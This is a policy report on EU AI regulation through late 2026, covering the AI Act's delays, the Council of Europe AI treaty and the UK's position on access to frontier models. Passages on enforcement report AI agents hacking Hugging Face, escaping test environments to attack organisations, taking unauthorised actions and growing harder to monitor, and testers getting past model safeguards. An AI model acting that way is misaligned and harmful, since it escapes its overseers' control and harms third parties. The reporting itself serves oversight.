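Germany has 145 times as many people as Malta but only 16 times as many members of Parliament. The two have equal representation on the AI Board, where national officials coordinate how they apply the Act. The Board advises and does not impose fines, so a seat on it gives a state less influence than a vote on the law itself. Ireland chaired the Board's November 2026 meeting because it held the Council presidency. At that meeting, the Board agreed to start electing its chair for two-year terms, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A small state will no longer get the chair automatically, but one with a capable candidate could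 hold it for two years instead of six months.

The presidency is the strongest of these tools. The state that holds it runs the Council's meetings and negotiates with Parliament on behalf of all 27 states. Belgium, with 2.6% of the EU's population, used it to overcome France's opposition. Cyprus, with 0.2%, held it in the first half of 2026, when the institutions agreed on the first major revision of the Act. But other governments expect the presidency to mediate impartially, so a small state can more easily use it to save a deal than to win something for itself. Its usefulness also depends on luck, since a country that held it in 2019 had no AI law to negotiate. Norway adopts much of the EU's market law but, as a non-member, can't vote on it or hold the presidency.

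### The delays of 2025 and 2026

The Act takes effect in stages, and in 2025 pressure grew to postpone the remaining ones. In July, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had already called for a pause, and in November France and Germany proposed a one-year delay for high-risk uses. American firms also lobbied for looser rules, and the US government complained about the effects on cross-border innovation, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, thought the Act was losing support even among EU officials.

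The European Commission had rejected a pause in the summer, but on 19 November 2025 its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed one for the rules on high-risk AI. The proposal was part of a wider package to simplify digital law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said companies first needed technical standards and guidelines, and denied that the EU was backing down.

Parliament and the Council had hoped to agree in April 2026 but disagreed over machines, toys and other products that already have their own safety laws. They reached a deal in May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June. It became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

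The omnibus delayed those rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The new dates are fixed, so even if standards are late, only a new law could delay the rules again. The delay also has a lasting effect because, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin stays outside them unless its design changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid them for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

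The evidence that American pressure caused the delay is weak. The preamble attributes the delay to late standards and member states' slowness in setting up their own authorities. Joerg Heidrich, a German lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought the original date was practically impossible to meet. The rules on general-purpose models, which American companies had most reason to fear, stayed on schedule, although they would probably have been the first to go if Washington had dictated the omnibus.

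Critics of the Act were not satisfied either. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the demands on high-risk systems are excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic, so the EU has gained time without deciding how to use it.

The omnibus made the law stricter in two respects. It banned AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. It also gave the AI Office sole charge of AI built into the largest online platforms and, with some exceptions, of products such as ChatGPT that a company builds on its own model. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares the new powers over these products to those of a competition regulator. These powers include inspections and penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for as long as a breach continues.

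### What applies in December 2026

| Rules | Apply from | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, including social scoring | February 2025 | In force; fines of up to 7% of turnover |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force; AI Office can fine since August 2026 |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | In force |
| Ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | In force; fines of up to 7% of turnover |
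| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | December 2027 | Delayed by 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2028 | Delayed by 12 months |

Within weeks of gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as 24 August 2026, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives it as 29 August. The office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not joined its informal talks about compliance and had not published a summary of their training data, a year after the duty to do so began.

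Two sets of accidents provided a harder test. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission wrote to both companies in October to ask how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

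It is unclear whether the Act covers such accidents, because it exempts research and these agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. People quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. They expected formal proceedings in December or January. On 4 December the Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

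This case matters beyond Europe because the governments at Bletchley and Seoul described loss of control during development as a danger. If the Act turns out to apply only once a model is on sale, the most developed binding law on frontier AI does not cover the period in which some of the worst accidents could happen.

Enforcement also depends heavily on what companies choose to report. Three advocacy groups and several researchers point out in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what developers themselves declare. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself. A treaty between rival states would require the same ability, and the AI Office is one of the few bodies with the legal powers to develop it.

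### The Brussels effect

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Its best-known example is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which led many firms to rebuild their systems worldwide. The term does not cover companies that follow EU rules only when they sell in Europe.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over whether AI companies will apply EU rules worldwide. One view, drawn from a 2026 paper by Christoph, is that companies can easily limit their compliance with the AI Act to the European market, because they can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation only to Europeans. On this view, storing data in two different ways was expensive, but keeping two sets of paperwork is cheap. The opposing view, from a 2025 paper by Iradukunda, is that the Code's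 safety measures apply to the model itself, so a developer that has tested a model and trained it to refuse dangerous requests to satisfy the EU will not build a second, more dangerous one for other markets.

Both arguments can be right about different duties. Developers can vary summaries and technical files by country, but tests and safeguards built into a model tend to apply wherever it is used. Even so, it is hard to credit the Act with safeguards that companies had already promised at Seoul or that their customers wanted anyway. Proving the Act's influence would require a case in which a developer changed a model worldwide because the AI Office insisted, and by December 2026 the office had held its full powers for only four months.

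Some companies have kept products out of Europe instead. In 2024 Meta withheld image-processing versions of its Llama model from the EU, and Apple postponed several AI features there. Meta's main obstacle was data protection law and Apple's was competition rules, so neither case is much evidence about the AI Act, but both show that firms do not always adapt to a large market's rules. Resistance to the Act itself has been milder, and the clearest example is Meta's refusal to sign the Code.

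Governments have borrowed the EU's vocabulary more readily than its duties. Schwab and colleagues trace the legal concept of general-purpose AI to the Act. They then examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions with influence over AI but no frontier developer of their own, counting the EU as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas that the study covers:

- assessing systemic risks
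- evaluating models
- prohibiting certain practices
- reporting serious incidents

Only 22% of the provisions in the sample were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU required developers to have their models evaluated. Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties in the sample, and Brazil and Chile were ahead of several G7 members. However, a draft's resemblance to the EU's AI Act does not prove that its drafters copied the Act.

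The United States falls outside that sample. California's SB 53 regulates many of the same companies as the Act, but it seems to have been developed separately rather than copied from it. Its threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the Act's, and it uses categories of harm with no direct counterpart in EU law.

Anton Leicht, a critic whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks that the Act has faltered, that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that foreign regulation of technology worked only while few people paid attention to it. He has been right about the high-risk rules, but the model rules arrived on time. It is still unclear whether he is right about the politics of enforcement. When the EU fined Google €890 million under a separate competition law in July 2026, Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened severe consequences.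 The Commission does not yet know how the US would react to a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic.

### More influence, or less

The argument that a bloc multiplies a small state's influence is strongest on the power to make firms comply. Malta has 574,000 inhabitants and the EU 452 million. An AI company that disliked a Maltese law could stop selling there with little loss, whereas leaving the EU would mean giving up one of the richest markets in the world. Malta would also struggle to employ even a team as small as the AI Office's, which has 38 people working on safety. Two of the 19 other jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study, Brazil and Nigeria, offer a rough comparison. Each has more than twice Germany's population, but neither had imposed a binding duty of evaluation on developers. This suggests that even a large country finds such rules difficult to make alone, although Brazil and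 Nigeria may simply have had other priorities.

The drawback is that the common rule may not be the one a state wanted. France is the clearest case. It had a developer to protect, the second-largest population in the EU and two large allies, but it won only a passage in the preamble and a promise to update a number. A small state without an AI industry gives up less, because it had little prospect of regulating OpenAI on its own terms. The drawback therefore mostly affects the larger members and any small one with unusual views. Common rules also tend to shift the power to make treaties on the same subject from the members to the EU.

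The bloc was slow. More than five years passed between the Commission's proposal and the day it could first fine a model developer. California's SB 53 took about a year from introduction to entry into force, although the governor had vetoed a more ambitious bill a few months earlier and the law that passed demands less. Having 27 members explains only part of the EU's delay. The Act deliberately gave companies time to prepare, and the omnibus went from proposal to law in under eight months once everyone faced the same deadline. But the late national authorities were a direct result of requiring each state to set up part of the enforcement system, and they helped to hold up the high-risk rules for everybody, including the states that were ready.

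The omnibus reduced that dependence for the largest AI products by moving their supervision to the AI Office, which left national regulators less free to act. An Estonian regulator that thinks ChatGPT breaks the Act normally cannot open its own case under that law. It has to ask the AI Office, which has four months to say whether it will take up the matter.

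## 2022 to 2026: the Council of Europe treaty and who signs for EU members

While the EU was writing its AI Act, its members were also negotiating an AI treaty in the Council of Europe, an organisation founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg. It has 46 member countries, including all 27 in the EU (Brown, 2024, *New Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). People often confuse it with the Council of the EU, but the two are separate. The Council of Europe drafts treaties, and each state decides whether to join them.

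A Council of Europe committee began studying the case for an AI treaty in 2019, and another drafted the text from 2022. According to the Council, all 46 members took part, along with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico but not China. Foreign ministers adopted the text in May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom signed that day. Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention* quotes Commission President Ursula von der Leyen as saying that the AI Act was "going global". That was an exaggeration, because the treaty has no equivalent of the Act's rules on frontier models.

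### What the treaty requires

The treaty, officially a "framework convention", sets out principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy, and leaves each party to put them into its own law (Council of Europe, 2024). For example, if a welfare office relied on an AI system to refuse someone a benefit, the state would have to make sure that the office had documented the system, that the applicant could learn enough to contest the decision, and that an authority would hear the complaint.

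Parties must also assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights and democracy, and require testing before first use "where appropriate". They must consider whether to ban some uses, but they don't have to ban any. Most of the duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state need not change its laws if they already meet those duties.

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party can either apply the same principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures". Each party states its choice in a declaration, which it may change at any time. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act.

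The treaty does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Enforcement is weak. Each party must set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance and, within two years of joining, report on what it has done. A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, can discuss the reports and recommend how to interpret the treaty. It cannot fine anyone, and the treaty has no court to enforce it. Governments that disagree have to negotiate, and a party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

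### Was the text weakened?

Critics say that negotiators weakened the treaty to keep the United States and other observers involved. The first draft was broader than the final text. The table compares the two, using the descriptions in two Council of the European Union documents, *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022) and the earlier *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022).

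| Subject | First draft, 2022 | Treaty, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Rules for systems that public or private bodies provide and use | Each party chooses how to deal with private companies |
| National security | Included | Parties need not apply the treaty |
| Most dangerous systems | Additional measures for "unacceptable" and "significant" risk | Each party considers whether it needs a ban |
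| Risk assessment | A common method planned for an appendix | General criteria, with no appendix |

The charge is most convincing on private companies. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* describes the choice between two options as a combination of EU and US priorities. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the treaty to be less effective because it exempts most private-sector activity. "Exempts" is slightly too strong, since every party must address the risks from companies in some way, but a government can still choose to do very little.

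The United States was only partly responsible for the treaty's national security exemption, which would probably have had European supporters even if no Americans had taken part in the negotiations. In October 2022 the Czech government, which then chaired the Council of the EU, gave the other members two possible sets of negotiating instructions. Under one, the Commission would have had to get national security excluded from the treaty, so that the treaty's scope matched the AI Act's.

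The European Commission, which negotiated the treaty for the EU, defends the looseness of the text. Its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) describes the treaty as a common minimum standard that lets parties design their own rules and go further if they wish, and lists wide international reach among the EU's aims. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the freedom to fit the measures to each country's legal system, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

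This is a reasonable defence of a first treaty, but the treaty adds little inside the EU, which already has a stricter law. Most of its value therefore lies in countries without such a law, and those countries also gain most from the freedom to choose "other appropriate measures". The concessions have so far led the United States to sign the treaty but not to ratify it.

### One ratification out of five

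The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. As of 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, and only the EU had ratified. Even if four states had ratified the next day, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027. It was therefore not in force in December 2026, more than two years after it opened for signature.

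The EU ratified the treaty 20 months after signing it. The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ministers approved the treaty in April, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification on 15 May.

Fifteen of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU have signed the treaty; Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not. The other five signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, which in September 2025 became the first Latin American country to sign.

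Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business newspaper, gives two explanations for the delay in ratification. Ratifying can require a vote in parliament, legal reviews and new laws, whereas signing is quick. Some governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually turn vague principles into firmer expectations. The article draws on Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer who calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but has worked mainly as a signal. Governments get credit for supporting human rights when they sign, and ratifying brings little more credit and a lot more work.

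The EU's way of joining makes it harder to reach the required three ratifications by Council of Europe member states. The EU counts as one signatory and is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Germany and France, as EU members, may not ratify separately. Ratification by San Marino, which is outside the EU and has about 34,000 inhabitants, would count.

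### Why the EU signs for its members

EU law divides competence, the legal power to act, into several kinds. If competence is exclusive, only the EU can make laws or treaties, unless it authorises its members to do so. If competence is shared, members can act as long as the EU has not. Rules for the EU's single market normally fall under shared competence, so at first sight each member could have signed an AI treaty for itself.

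A rule that the Court of Justice (1971) established in a dispute about lorry drivers prevents this. The six members of the European Community, the EU's predecessor, were negotiating an agreement with other European states on drivers' working hours. The Community had adopted its own regulation on the subject in 1969. The Court held that once common rules exist, members may no longer, alone or together, take on obligations towards outside countries that affect those rules or alter their scope. Otherwise a member could promise another country something that the common rules forbid. The Commission lost the case because the talks had begun before the regulation existed, but the principle is now in the EU's founding treaties.

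A second judgment, the EU Court of Justice's *European Commission v Council of European Union* (2014), showed how little conflict with EU rules is needed to give the EU exclusive competence. It also involved a planned Council of Europe treaty, on broadcasters' rights. Ministers had authorised the Commission and the member states to negotiate side by side, and Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Czechia and Britain defended the arrangement in court. The judges annulled it, holding that the EU's competence was exclusive because EU rules already covered the area "to a large extent" and the negotiations might affect them. This was a significant loss for the member states in a field where, as Woods and Peers (2014) point out, markets had traditionally been national. Wolters Kluwer's *It takes one to tango?* objected that the "mere possibility" of an effect on EU law was now enough to exclude the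 member states.

The same reasoning determined who could join the AI treaty. In November 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, ministers authorised the Commission to negotiate only on matters of exclusive EU competence and left open whether members might sign as well. By June 2024 the Act had passed. The Commission then argued that the treaty and the Act had the same scope, so the treaty might affect common rules and only the EU could join. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2024/2218* (2024) accepted this conclusion, though it said only that the two texts coincided "to a large extent".

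The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024) records 24 votes in favour and three abstentions. The vote passed despite Portugal's objections that the treaty does not completely exclude national security, since security activities must still respect international law, and that the EU and its member states still share competence over anything the AI Act leaves out.

The EU's founding treaties also require members to help it carry out its tasks, a duty known as sincere cooperation. Under the 2022 mandate, members could attend the negotiations as members of the Council of Europe, but they had to support the EU's negotiator. On matters of shared competence, they had to work closely with the Commission so that the EU presented a single position. A member therefore has less freedom than its place in the negotiations suggests, even where it has kept the right to sign.

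### One position, and perhaps one vote

The 27 EU members gained a negotiator, the Commission, that the other parties could hardly ignore. The Commission set out to make the treaty compatible with the AI Act and succeeded. The treaty and the Act define an AI system in much the same way because both borrowed from the OECD, so similar wording is not always proof of EU influence.

What the members gave up will be clearer once the Conference of the Parties meets. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved ratification, says that the EU will ask for 27 votes there. If all the current signatories joined and every other party had one vote, the EU would have 27 of 47 votes, a majority, instead of one of 21. The parties must adopt the conference's rules by consensus, so any of them could refuse the request, and a country that did not want the EU to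 outvote all the others would have good reason to refuse.

If the EU does not get its 27 votes, the ministers want the Commission to propose that member states join the treaty alongside the EU. France insisted on this in 2024 and said that it would otherwise consider "all appropriate steps". The Commission promised only to think about other options, and said that it alone decides what to propose.

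Malta can send one official to accompany the European Commission's team and has a say over the EU's position. San Marino will have its own seat if it ratifies the treaty. Malta has a better chance of shaping the result because it belongs to a bloc whose market matters to AI companies, but it cannot dissent publicly or join the treaty early to set an example.

Exclusive competence can also hurt countries outside the EU. According to a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, plans to update an older treaty on television stopped in 2011 after the Commission objected that only the Commission could act for EU members. Thirteen of the 33 states that had ratified the treaty were outside the EU, and they were left with outdated rules.

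### Who would sign a treaty on frontier AI

EU members can still make their own agreements on defence and national security, and the 2026 decision bars the Commission from discussing national security at the Conference of the Parties. The decision also requires the division of powers to be assessed afresh for every future AI agreement. The human rights treaty therefore does not settle who would sign a treaty on frontier AI, though existing case law suggests some answers.

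| Subject of a future treaty | Do common EU rules cover it? | Who would probably join |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties for commercial models | Largely, through the AI Act | The EU alone |
| Military AI | No | Each member state |
| All frontier training, civilian and military | Partly | The EU and its members together |

A treaty meant to stop a race between states would probably have to be signed by both the EU and its member states, because a limit on companies alone would let governments continue in their own laboratories. France, the EU's only nuclear power, could then refuse to sign. Ratification would normally require 27 national procedures as well as the EU's, making it easier for one reluctant parliament to delay the treaty.

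Research before a model's release is harder to classify. The AI Act largely exempts it, so by Portugal's reasoning member states could still make treaties about it. The Commission could answer that limits on training would inevitably affect the Act's rules for finished models, and the 2014 judgment would support that argument. The lawsuit that led to that judgment took two and a half years, so governments that wanted a quick agreement on frontier AI would benefit from settling who signs before negotiations begin.

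## 2020 to 2026: the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland outside the EU

Britain, Norway and Switzerland each signed the Council of Europe treaty in their own names, which Germany and France cannot do. All three are rich European democracies that trade heavily with the EU, so they come closest to showing what a country gains or loses by being outside it. Britain left in January 2020, and its transition period ended that December, four months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Norway follows most of the EU's market law, and Switzerland follows some of it.

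These countries differ from EU members and from each other in ways that make it hard to isolate the effect of being outside the bloc. Britain has about 69 million people, close intelligence ties with the United States and a large AI industry, including Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned. Norway has under 6 million people and belongs to NATO. Switzerland has about 9 million and is neutral. Any of these differences could explain why Britain is listened to when Malta is not. For each thing an outsider achieved, it therefore helps to ask whether an EU member could have done the same.

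### What Britain gave up

As an EU member, Britain had a vote in the Council, 73 seats in the European Parliament and officials in the working groups that go through draft laws line by line. If it were still a member, it would have about 13% of the EU's population, roughly the same share as France.

Britain's absence from the EU could have mattered in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy were one state short of a blocking minority against the AI Act. The British government of the time preferred light regulation, so it was a plausible ally. But once Germany and Italy gave way, Britain and France could not have blocked the law, because together they would have had only about 26% of the EU's population.

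Sceptics argued in 2023 that Brexit had also made Britain less useful to Washington. Before Brexit, a British minister could press in the Council of the EU for wording that suited American companies. Afterwards, US officials had to take their concerns to Brussels themselves, and they could do so through the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, where Britain had no seat. The counterargument was that Britain could offer speed and technical skill. Rishi Sunak announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023 and held it that November, and Britain had a team testing frontier models while the EU was still negotiating its AI law. The counterargument looked stronger until 2026, when Washington began to restrict who could see American models.

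### What Britain did alone

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and instead asked its existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness. Neil Ross, a policy consultant who wrote the technology chapter of Barnard, Dayan and colleagues' *UK-EU Alignment and Divergence* (2026), considers AI the only part of technology policy in which Britain has truly gained an advantage from Brexit. In his view, the EU vindicated the British approach when it rewrote its draft at a late stage, and again when it tried to lighten the Act in 2025. OpenAI chose London for its first office abroad, and American technology firms announced £31 billion of investment in Britain after Donald Trump's second state visit.

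The investment is weak evidence for the benefits of light rules. London had DeepMind, strong universities and plenty of engineers before Brexit, and OpenAI opened an office in Dublin soon after the London one. The EU's market also continued to constrain British law after Britain lost its vote in the EU. Ross describes how the government planned to loosen the data protection law it had inherited from the EU, then settled for small changes because the EU could have ended the free flow of personal data to Britain.

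Of Britain's three best-known choices on AI, only the decision not to have an AI Act required leaving the EU. France, an EU member, hosted the third summit in February 2025 and has its own seat in the international network of institutes. EU law does not stop members from hiring engineers to test models. Brexit may have indirectly encouraged the other two choices, since a government with no say over EU law has more reason to look for another role, but this is hard to prove.

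Light rules have also left Britain with few legal powers over the companies. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, and in June 2026 a member of the House of Lords was still asking about the promised bill. That November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the British approach, including no statutory right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system. The EU's AI Office has had some version of all three since August 2026.

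The UK government announced plans of its own on 12 October. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, they include amending a cybersecurity bill to cover loss-of-control risks and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She added that the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as operators of essential services.

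Abroad, Britain is trying to repeat the Bletchley method. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, wants to use the British presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers disclose the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
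- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute. A host can raise these points with the American and Chinese leaders, which is more than most countries can do, but it cannot make either of them agree. Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* disagreed about how far he would get. One compared the role to Harold Macmillan's as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev, while another criticised Burnham for taking so long to engage with the subject.

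### Who got to see Mythos

Access to new models gives the most direct comparison between Britain and the EU, because in 2026 both wanted it from the same companies. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and restricted it to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview almost immediately. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier frontier models. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

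The EU was much further behind. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the Commission would not say whether the AI Office had access to the model, and Germany's cybersecurity agency had talked to Anthropic but had not been able to test it. In May, the Commission said it had been trying for weeks to get access, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI, by contrast, shared a specialised cybersecurity model with the AI Office. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups then demanded that Anthropic give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and Anthropic offered it around the end of the month.

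### The suspension of June 2026

Before ENISA could start, the US government intervened. The sequence of events is set out in Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026):

- On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered even foreigners who worked for American companies. Anthropic responded by cutting off all users within a day.
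- On 26 June Anthropic said the government had let it give Mythos 5 to a select group of companies and agencies, all of them American.
- On 30 June the department lifted the order, and Fable 5 returned to the public worldwide the next day.

The suspension did happen, and both Americans and foreigners lost access. It lasted less than three weeks for Fable 5, but foreign institutions waited much longer for access to Mythos.

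Keir Starmer's government spent a weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The article also says a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. That rests on a single anonymous source. A minister told the House of Lords only that Britain was in touch with the US government, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Hansard, the parliamentary record. She also confirmed that the AI Security Institute had tested both models before their launch. Britain therefore knew more than its neighbours about what the models could do, but its businesses still lost access to them.

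The same debate showed that the institute had little power to act on its findings. A peer said the institute's testers had found ways around the models' safeguards before the launch, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister was asked to give the institute a legal power to delay or prevent a launch, and replied that existing regulators were best placed to handle the risks in their own sectors.

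The EU protested, with a Commission spokesperson saying that such measures should not discriminate against partners and that the Commission was studying the consequences for European users (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The AI Act did not help, because the AI Office cannot order an American company to export what the US government has barred it from exporting. The size of the EU's market gives it much less leverage over a government that forbids a sale than over a company that wants to make one. Norwegian and Swiss users lost access in the same way and also had to wait for the US government to reverse its decision.

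### Washington goes first

Britain had lost its privileged position by the end of the summer. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the AI Security Institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had received the model.

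Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had examined them. A senior US official quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* said this was American policy for every new frontier model. The institute's earlier access, including to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a few weeks before, is hard to reconcile with that claim, so the policy was probably newer or looser than the official suggested.

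ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, when it was no longer the latest version. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that this followed months of wrangling over the type and scope of access.

| Model | UK AI Security Institute | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Tested in April | No access by May, despite weeks of requests |
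| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Tested before launch | ENISA received it in September |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Not available before launch | Not available to ENISA when it received Mythos 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Tested before launch | ENISA received it about a week after launch |

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models (cited in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Narayan said Britain had worked closely with the US to keep its access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

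The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* explains that all of Britain's access depends on voluntary agreements with the companies. The EU's access also looks like an agreement, though this is less clear. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* treats ENISA's tests as one of the first practical uses of the AI Act, whose enforcement powers had taken effect five weeks earlier. But ENISA does not enforce the Act, and the Commission attributed the breakthrough to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, without saying whether political pressure had contributed. The new powers may still have made Anthropic more willing to talk.

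The AI Office has used its legal powers mainly to ask questions. It is less certain whether it can insist on testing a model before release. Stan (2026) says in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can, but this is disputable because the Act exempts research. Companies' answers also have limits. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. In August, British testers had caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions by running the models themselves. A skilled team with access to the models can find out more about this kind of problem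 than a regulator can by sending companies questions.

British commentators drew opposite lessons from the September refusals. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. A British law would help against a reluctant company, but if the White House ordered the refusal, Britain could only ban the untested model, and a developer might well give up 69 million customers for a while. The EU could threaten the same ban with a market more than six times as large, so Newton-Rex's remedy works better for a bloc than for Britain alone.

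### Norway: the rules without the vote

Norway voted against joining the EU in 1994 and takes part in the single market through the European Economic Area (EEA), together with Iceland and Liechtenstein. Curtice, Portes and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years On*, describe how an EU law reaches these countries:

1. While the Commission prepares a law, Norwegian experts can take part on the same footing as experts from member states. Once it has made a proposal, the three countries can send joint comments.
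2. The EU adopts the law, and Norway has no vote.
3. Experts from the three countries spend up to 16 weeks, in the standard procedure, working out whether the law belongs in the EEA and needs adapting.
4. A joint committee with the EU adds the law to the EEA agreement, and each country then puts it into national law. A separate surveillance authority can take action against a country that fails to do so.

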